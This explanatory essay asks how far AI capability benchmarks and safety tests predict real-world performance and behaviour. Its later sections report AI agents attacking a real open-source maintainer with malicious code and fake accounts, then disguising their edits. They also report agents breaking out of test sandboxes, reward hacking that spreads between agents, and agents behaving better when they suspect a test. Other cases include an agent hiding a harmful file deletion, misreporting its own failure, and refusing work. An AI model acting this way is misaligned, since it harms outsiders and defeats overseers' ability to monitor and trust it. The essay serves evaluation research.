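GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's programming tool Codex, scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro but between 64 and 84 on the other tests in Artificial Analysis's programming index. The Decoder reports that when Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, the system's overall score rose from 65 to 76 and it overtook a competitor. A customer might have chosen differently a week earlier, even though neither system had changed. Artificial Analysis had good reasons to replace the benchmark, but it would take evidence from use to show whether the higher score is closer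 to what the customer will experience.

### Smaller claims need fewer steps

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that validity depends on the claim people make from a test, not on the test alone. Their example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Its score is reasonable evidence that it can also answer textbook questions on linear algebra, which call for similar techniques, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

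Salaudeen and colleagues say that an imperfect test can still support a narrower claim. This is close to Parker's view that a climate model can be adequate for one purpose and inadequate for another. It is also a fair answer to anyone who would throw out a benchmark because it fails to measure "reasoning". Someone can check a claim about how a system performs on a textbook directly, by giving it the textbook, but no single test would settle a claim about expert reasoning.

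A modest claim is safer partly because it depends on fewer assumptions. Suppose each of the four steps from the score to success in use has an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others. A claim that depends only on the grading being right then has an 80 per cent chance of being sound, while one that depends on all four steps has a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴).

Chandra and colleagues conclude only that leading AI systems can solve well-defined physics problems very accurately, and their evidence for this is strong. They say explicitly that this does not show an ability to do physics research, which also involves choosing the right questions.

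Many decisions, however, need a larger claim. The tax company can safely say that its system matched the accountants on 460 of 500 questions, but it has to decide whether to let the system advise customers. Regulators have the same problem. Salaudeen and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying AI systems by the risk they pose to society. A regulator who uses a benchmark this way relies on a claim about risk, even if the benchmark's designers claimed only that it measures accuracy on a set of questions.

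## Do capability scores predict what AI systems achieve in use?

AI developers can check their scores against results much sooner than the modellers of Yucca Mountain can, because people start using a new system as soon as it is released. But some results are easier to judge than others, and test scores are most strongly linked to useful results where the checking is strictest. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, and satellite images show where a hurricane went, but someone has to judge whether a research report is good enough to publish.

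### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics is a closed system, so people can verify its results in the strict sense that Oreskes and colleagues gave the word. Many mathematicians now write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem is true whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

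Lean can check a proof, but not whether the theorem is the one people wanted. If somebody asks for a proof about prime numbers but accidentally defines "prime" to mean "odd", a correct proof about odd numbers would pass, so a person who knows the subject has to read the definitions. When an OpenAI system proved a result in Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei, the company appointed physicists to examine it. They affirmed the computer-checked version, according to *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026). OpenAI had not yet released the written proof, which runs to 1,147 pages. Nobody needs those pages to know that the theorem is true, but mathematicians will probably want them to understand why.

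In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased system solved, or made progress on, 372 mathematical problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) traced the withdrawals to a sign error, which the proof checker Lean would have rejected. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable code (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026), and mathematicians have to check the other 400 or so by reading them.

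*New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the system about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The system made progress on about 9 per cent of them, which is remarkable for so little guidance. The theorems it proved are certain, but the wider claim that it can do mathematical research is not, because the 9 per cent describes only one set of problems and the next 4,000 might be harder.

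Skill at proving theorems may not carry over to research that has no proof checker. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. AI systems had to invent a machine-learning technique as useful as one from a recent paper they had never seen. They ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but the best attempt produced only 15 per cent of the improvement that the human technique did. Epoch had tried only one technique at that point, so a different technique might have given a very different figure.

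### Hurricanes and proteins

Hurricane forecasters study an open system, but they soon find out whether their forecasts were right. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI forecasts since June 2025. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's system is about as accurate three days ahead as earlier models were two days ahead. The system is also a model in the earth scientists' sense, because it represents the atmosphere.

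Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared the model's forecasts with the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model's errors in predicting the storms' paths were smaller than those of the center's official forecasts, by up to 30 per cent at five days. It predicted the storms' strength about as well as the official forecasts did.

This is much stronger evidence than a test score, because the system had to predict storms that had not happened yet, but it covers only part of one season. Forecasters issue many forecasts for each storm, and if a system misjudges the winds around that storm, most of those forecasts will be wrong in the same direction. A hundred forecasts of five storms therefore provide far less evidence than a hundred independent tests. The Australian droughts also show that a good record in ordinary years may not hold in an extreme one.

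Biologists can check a protein design by making the protein and measuring whether it attaches to its target. Of 322 proteins that OpenAI designed with GPT-6.2, 35 did so, as Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, reports. An 11 per cent success rate would be dreadful for a tax adviser. It can be very useful to a biologist who is able to test hundreds of candidates and keep the few that work. How much a given error rate matters depends largely on how cheaply somebody can find the errors. (Attaching to a target is also only an early step towards a medicine.)

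### Programmers with and without AI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the most careful early study of AI in everyday work. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers from large open-source projects, who chose 246 tasks from their to-do lists and split the big ones into pieces of an hour or two. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI.

Experienced programmers assumed that AI would save them time (Rogelberg, 2026). METR (2026) estimates that they took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. On average, the programmers' own estimates were about 40 percentage points too favourable to AI.

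METR's tests of systems working alone had given more hopeful results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic system from that period, could complete about half of the programming tasks that take a person an hour. Such a system can still slow a programmer down when its code fails. Suppose a programmer spends 30 minutes instructing the system and checking its code on a job that would take an hour without it. The job takes only those 30 minutes if the code works, but 90 minutes if the programmer has to start again.

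average time = 30 + (1 − success rate) × 60

At a success rate of 50 per cent, the task takes 60 minutes on average, the same as without AI. At 40 per cent it takes 66 minutes, and at 80 per cent it takes 42. A system with the same score can save or lose time, depending on how long the checking takes.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial spent 18 per cent less time on tasks when they used AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The newcomers spent 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have saved neither group any time.

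METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did join said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. In addition, people who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long a single task had taken.

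If programmers hold back tasks where AI would help, a study can miss most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save two hours out of ten, or 20 per cent. If the programmer holds back three of the four tasks where AI helps, METR sees a saving of half an hour out of seven, or 7 per cent.

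*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), uses the published data to estimate a speedup of 6 per cent overall, but 12 per cent on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So programmers may have some idea of where AI helps, even though they badly misjudged the size of the effect in the first trial.

METR thinks AI probably speeds these programmers up more than it did in early 2025, but says its data are very weak evidence of how much more. That seems right. Citing the 19 per cent slowdown as a fact about today's systems would be a mistake, and so would replacing it with programmers' own reports, which were so wrong the first time.

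### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI tested AI systems more directly by giving them its own staff's work. In the October round, six systems attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the standards it applies to employees.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading systems, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye still consider this a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The unmet requirements also tended to be the hard ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the systems it was testing, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this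 as a finding about those systems' abilities, although its own set-up had caused the problem.

In November Epoch tested six newer systems, and none met its standard on any task, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. But on Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher.

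A gap of 17 points between two systems with nearly the same index score is weaker evidence against the index than it seems, because one result can move the average a lot when there are few tasks. In a set as small as October's 11 tasks, one piece of work that scores 0 instead of 80 lowers the average by 7 points. Epoch's staff also judged the work by their own standards, and another employer might care about different faults.

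The index may also hide differences that its component scores would show. Lee's earlier *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks, but on software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A company choosing a model for programming would have done better to look at the software engineering score.

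The Remote Labor Index takes its tasks from paid freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of projects when the test first appeared. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent. This is a fast rise, but a client would still have rejected about five in six projects from a system that did very well on ordinary benchmarks.

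### Right once or right every time

Most benchmarks report how often a system is right on a single try. Someone who uses a system for the same kind of job all day also needs to know whether it will be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Google researchers designed to measure this.

The test has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They come in 136 groups of four, and the questions in each group differ only in details such as names or layout. The original question in each group had to be one that at least three out of four people solved with nothing more than pen and paper.

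Each AI system answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four tries at each of the four questions in a group, 16 answers in all, would all be correct. This standard is harsh enough that a system with 23 of its 24 answers right scores only 33 per cent for the group, because four tries picked at random from the six at the question it missed once will exclude the wrong answer only a third of the time.

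The five best of the 18 systems scored 96 to 98 per cent on single tries, but averaged 85.8 per cent when all 16 answers had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

Astra's figures show that it matters how errors are spread. It was right on 97.8 per cent of single tries. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 answers right for about 70 per cent of the groups (0.978¹⁶). It did so for 92.4 per cent, because it nearly always missed the same questions. A company that asks one of those exact questions will see the mistake the first time, whereas a mistake that turns up on one try in six may well go unnoticed. But trying one question of each kind would miss most of these mistakes, because when one of the 12 best systems failed anywhere in a group, it usually failed on only one of the four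 questions.

These percentages don't measure how often AI systems fail at simple tasks in general, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of the systems they tried while writing the test had got it wrong. People got 90.8 per cent of the original questions right, which is lower than the best systems' single-try scores, but they were not asked the same question 16 times.

People and AI systems fail at different things, though. Mistakes in reading images made up 73 per cent of the systems' wrong answers, while people did best on image-reading questions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had already listed counting objects in an image among the simple tasks that systems capable of expert-level mathematics failed at. An employer who judges an AI system by what a person with the same exam results could do will therefore often be wrong.

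### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Companies and governments worry that AI could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus, and they have mostly estimated this risk with written tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised beginners' accuracy on such tests from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Their average score on one virology test rose from 0.051 to 0.277.

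In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested in a randomised trial whether this help carries over to a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that call for some of the same skills. One group could use the internet and leading AI systems with the companies' safety filters switched off, while the other could use only the internet.

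Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). People in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped them.

A written test requires only a correct answer from the AI system, but a beginner using the system in a laboratory also has to know what to ask, notice when the advice is wrong and carry out the steps by hand. The AI systems were quite good at giving step-by-step instructions but often got specialised details wrong, and a beginner would find those errors hard to notice.

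AI may have made a difference in the trial. So few people finished that even a doubling of the success rate, from five people to ten, could easily have gone undetected. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In an analysis not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The improvement in the written study was more than threefold, from 5 to 17 per cent.

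So the written tests probably overstated how much these systems helped beginners in practice. But the two studies had different participants and tasks, and the laboratory trial used AI systems from mid-2025, so it provides little reassurance about the systems of late 2026. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues call for more laboratory trials as AI improves.

### Scores that were right, or too low

Some high scores have been good predictors of what AI systems achieve in use. OpenAI reported in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the system scored 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. Fable 5.1 became so reliable at making basic charts that Epoch's staff dropped the task from their test and now partly automate it.

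The Remote Labor Index shows that results in use have improved as benchmark scores have risen. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two things that rise over the same period will appear related. Comparing systems of the same age is a better check, and the evidence from those comparisons is mixed.

A test can also underestimate an AI system if the testers use poor settings or tools. For most systems, one such setting is how much effort they spend on reasoning before they answer. In Humanity's First Exam, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right for 80.5 per cent of the groups at high effort, but 63.1 per cent at low effort. The difference was larger on mathematics and similar questions, with 97.5 per cent at high effort and 55.1 per cent at low effort. On questions about images, it was about 3 points.

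The lower figure, from the low-effort setting, is misleading as an upper limit on what a system can do, which safety testers often need. But if a company plans to run the system on that setting, the figure is the better guide to what its customers will get.

Differences in tools also complicate comparisons over time. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer systems on its Remote Labor Index better software for carrying out the projects. The rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent therefore reflects both better AI and better tools, and the older systems might have scored higher with the newer software.

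### How large is the gap?

The gap between capability scores and performance in use varies by task. It is close to zero for proofs in Lean and small for forecasts of hurricane tracks, where the test and the job are almost the same. It was large for beginners working in a laboratory. For office work, it depends on whether a customer can use a result that is two-thirds right.

A constant gap would do little harm. If every benchmark overstated every system's usefulness by 20 points, buyers could subtract 20 and still choose the best one. But the order of the systems changes too:

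| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Roughly tied | Roughly tied |
| Humanity's First Exam, all 16 answers right | 92.4% | 73.7% |
| Epoch's own work | 65% | 82% |

A further test, GDPx, has 206 professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it bad at software engineering. All these results could be correct, since the tests require different skills. Someone choosing between the two systems would have to decide which test is most like the job.

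Testers have little theory to help them with that decision. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the regularities researchers have found in AI mostly hold only in closely related settings, whereas the gravity people measure on the ground also keeps the Moon in orbit. Climate scientists can at least use known physics when they project beyond their records. An AI developer facing a new kind of work usually has to try the system on a sample of that work and have somebody competent check the results.

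## Do safety tests predict how AI systems behave in use?

A company can find out whether an AI system does good work by trying it on a sample of the job, but this is much less useful for finding out whether the system will do something dangerous. Dangerous behaviour may be too rare to appear in any sample of practical size, and some of the harms that worry developers have never happened. As at Yucca Mountain, people have to decide before they can find out whether they were right. Unlike an aquifer, an AI system may also behave differently when it classifies a situation as a test.

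### No failures in a thousand trials

Suppose the tax company runs 1,000 trial conversations and the system never reveals another customer's records. If the system really fails in a share p of conversations, and the trials are independent, the chance of this clean result is:

chance of no failures = (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

A system that fails once in 1,000 conversations would pass this test 37 per cent of the time. One that fails three times in 1,000 would still pass about 5 per cent of the time. So the company can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. (For other numbers of clean trials, dividing 3 by the number gives nearly the same answer as the formula.)

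If people use the system ten million times a day, a rate of 0.3 per cent means 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. To be equally confident that the system fails less than once a day on average, the company would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

Even these limits hold only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose the system fails only in an unusual situation that comes up once in 10,000 conversations, and then fails half the time. Ten million conversations a day would produce 500 failures, but a random sample of 1,000 has only a 5 per cent chance of containing even one. Testers therefore usually stage the dangerous situation on purpose. A few dozen staged trials would show that the system fails about half the time, but not how often its customers will create that situation:

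failure rate in use = how often the situation arises × how often the system fails in it

Clean results can also contain fewer real trials than they seem to. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four leading systems would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. (AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation.) The study confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two of the systems often refused some of the work. When a system refuses a task, testers learn little about what it would have done had it accepted. If half of 1,000 clean runs were refusals, the 0.3 per cent limit would double to 0.6 per cent.

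### The attack of July 2026

In July 2026 UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven AI systems, which had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* explains that the testers left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the systems could do.

One agent (an AI system that works through a task over many steps) went far outside the simulated network. Running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, then created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual internet traffic on 28 July, stopped all the runs within an hour, and later found no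 evidence of harm.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes Mythos 5's written reasoning, in which it judged that GitHub was probably real. It still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

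UK AISI accepted some of the blame because, in some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its limits. But agents also exceeded their limits when they had the instructions they needed. UK AISI warned that it had seen only a small number of events, under very specific conditions, and could not yet say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

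The 122 runs were not independent trials either, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used them. The formula for rare events assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely. That assumption may be badly wrong when many agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which could cheat on a task to pass an automatic check. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. A company that tests one agent at a time could therefore measure a low rate of cheating and see a much higher one when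 it runs hundreds together.

### What the system did and what it said

AISI then replayed the attack without the real internet. During a long task, software periodically replaces the record of an agent's work with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added facts to it. One such fact was that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let Mythos 5 continue, with another AI system simulating the results of its actions, or asked it about the situation instead.

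With about four facts added, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With 16 added, it still attacked in every replay where it continued the task. After the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 replays (12 per cent), though with so few replays the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent.

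Six of the seven systems in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The size of the gap between what they said and what they did depended on the question, and just three systems showed a clear gap when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Even so, Mythos 5 could easily have passed a safety test made up of questions about right and wrong. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports a similar problem in AISI's earlier cybersecurity tests, where all five systems cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

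Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasoning and found that every instance supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, a conclusion that would have allowed the attack to go ahead. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it arose because training had favoured finishing the task, but say their evidence for this cause is indirect.

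The replays began when Mythos 5 had already planned the attack and was about to carry it out, so they show how hard the model was to stop at that point but can't be used to estimate how often it would start such an attack.

### When the system suspects a test

To measure how often systems start such attacks, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and gave them to eight systems. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. They counted how often a system tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a system didn't go through with an attack, they noted why it stopped.

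| System | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
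| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but their reasons for not attacking support different predictions. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack where the obstacles were smaller. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task. Even so, if the 100 scenarios were a random sample of such challenges, it could attack in up to about 3 per cent of similar ones.

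The newer Anthropic systems, including Opus 5.5, were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect a test of their conduct, both during the runs and when the researchers asked them afterwards what the exercise was for. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs and identified a test of conduct 45 per cent of the time when asked. From reading the replays, the researchers concluded that a system that suspected such a test generally didn't attack.

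This creates another case of nonuniqueness. Suppose one system attacks in 2 per cent of all situations. Another attacks in 20 per cent of the situations it takes to be real, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90 per cent of the test situations, both systems will attack in 2 per cent of them. But in ordinary use, if the second system never suspected a test, it would attack ten times as often as the first.

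If testers look only at the runs in which a system showed no suspicion, those runs may still differ from the others in other ways, such as having easier or more realistic scenarios. A system may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently credit the lower attack rates to better training. Anthropic and AISI disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI's position is safer, because better training and better test recognition appeared in the same systems and nobody has yet separated their effects.

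A different suspicion can raise the score. A system that believes its surroundings are simulated may attack because it thinks there is nobody to harm. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24 per cent, and each of the others in less than 10 per cent. Astra's score of 32 per cent may therefore be higher than it would be on the real internet.

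Even so, the score should not be dismissed. In July, Mythos 5 attacked a real person while stating that the person was simulated, and some systems say they are in a simulation even during ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the system believes it is in a simulation. That seems right, because a system that is too quick to believe it is in a simulation will be dangerous outside the test too.

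These figures come from one kind of task. More generally, Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that systems more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Ulurmak and Kurban add that a claim about test recognition needs stated conditions, a total number of trials and a scoring procedure. For example, the figure for Mythos 5 was 2% or 45%, depending on whether anyone had asked.

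### Cheating in 25 scenarios

Most safety tests concern less dramatic behaviour than an attack on strangers. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests that includes how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating can mean tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

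Gray Swan tested 20 systems in 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The difference between the best and worst systems is far too large to be due to chance in a few runs.

The low scores are harder to interpret. Each is an average over the 25 scenarios, so 0.8 per cent could mean that Astra cheats equally rarely in all of them, or that it cheats in 20 per cent of runs in one scenario and never in the others (20 / 25 = 0.8). In the second case, a customer whose work resembles that one scenario would encounter cheating far more often than other customers. Running the same scenarios more times would make the average more precise but would not show how Astra behaves in other scenarios.

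The scenarios give an agent an opportunity to cheat, but much ordinary work may offer no tempting shortcut, so the percentages also don't estimate how often customers will catch these systems cheating. If only one task in 100 offered a shortcut, and a system took it 4 per cent of the time, it would cheat on 0.04 per cent of tasks, which is still 4,000 in every ten million.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, repeats the claim that small-scale cheating is a warning about higher-stakes situations. There is some support for this. According to *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Anthropic found in August that systems that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But a low cheating rate doesn't show that a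 system is safe when the stakes are high. GPT-6.2 Astra had Gray Swan's lowest cheating rate, while its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had the second-highest rate in AISI's simulated attacks. The two versions may behave differently, and safety tests often rank systems in different orders anyway.

### Counting misbehaviour outside the tests

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). In July, a group of agents escaped a test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. InternetUA reports that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

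Nineteen cases could be many or very few, depending on how many tasks the agents did and how many incidents nobody noticed. Users' reports have the same weakness. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 of them from public posts and describes them as reports, not verified events. An AI system sorted them into categories. About 6 per cent concern reward hacking, the usual term for this sort of cheating, and 3.4 per cent describe severe harm. These are shares of the complaints, so they can't be compared with Gray Swan's rates, which are shares of all runs. People also rarely post about an agent that did its job, and they can't report cheating they didn't notice.

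Anthropic has published both the number of serious incidents it found and the number of records it searched. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The systems were told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. It had missed some relevant records, and in August it discovered a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found no other incidents as serious.

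| What is counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions | 43 runs in AISI's July test | 1 in 5 |
| Serious incidents in Anthropic's first search | 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests | 1 in 47,000 |
| Serious incidents in its widest search | 481 million records of many kinds | 1 in 120 million |

The last two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,000, although they are based on nearly the same incidents. Most of the 481 million records probably come from tasks in which a system had no internet access and no reason to attack anything. None of the three rates reflects what customers experienced, because the tests ran without the usual safeguards and the records come largely from Anthropic's own testing and training.

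The search could also have missed incidents. An automatic scan reduced the 481 million records to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's assessment that its monitoring program would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the four incidents, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Such failures are harder to count, whether a person or a program reviews the records.

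For a fair comparison with Gray Swan's rates, a developer would need to sample real tasks at random, including those nobody complained about. Reviewers would have to apply Gray Swan's definition of cheating and record whether each task offered an opportunity to cheat. The sample would also have to come from the same version of the system that was tested, with the same safeguards. The developer could then compare how often the system cheated per opportunity in the test and in use.

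### Behaviour that public benchmarks leave out

If no test covers an ability, there is no prediction to check against how the system behaves in use. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis in which researchers matched 194,955 questions from public benchmarks to a list of AI capabilities drawn from the European Union's AI Act. Of the questions relevant to regulators, 61.6 per cent concerned a system's tendency to invent facts and 31.2 per cent its reliability. None covered the abilities that would matter most if people lost control of a system, such as evading human oversight, copying itself or developing other AI systems unaided.

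The finding is about public benchmarks, and others do test for such behaviour. AISI staged its simulated attacks, and Gray Swan classes cheating as a loss-of-control risk. But Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which also prevents outsiders from judging how closely the tasks resemble real work. Ordinary questions could not easily fill the gap. A system could correctly answer a question about copying itself without ever trying to do it, and Mythos 5 gave good answers about an attack that it went on to carry out.

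### Predictions and what came after

Anthropic found two recurring faults in its four incidents. The systems disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in the reports it released with earlier systems, but it judged the incidents to be more serious than anything in those reports. So the earlier tests had revealed both kinds of fault, but not how serious they could get.

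Some of that underestimate was predictable, because the worst event in hundreds of millions of records will usually be worse than the worst in a few thousand test runs, even if the runs are a perfect random sample. Anthropic also compared how severe the faults were rather than how often they occurred, so the comparison can't show whether they were more common than the tests implied.

AISI has made a prediction that somebody could check more precisely. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model attacked outsiders more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. After release, somebody could check whether the same was true on real cybersecurity work. But AISI ran the tests with the safety filters off, and most customers have them on, so if customers reported no attacks, the filters might be the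 reason. To find out, AISI would need to repeat the simulation with the filters on.

Developers can also make pre-release tests more like real use. OpenAI has built evaluations from past user traffic. In this kind of test, a new system answers requests that people sent to an older one, and the developer counts the failures to predict how often they will occur in use. After release, the developer can count the same kinds of failures in a fresh sample of conversations and check how accurate the prediction was. Because the requests are real, they give the system fewer signs that it is being tested.

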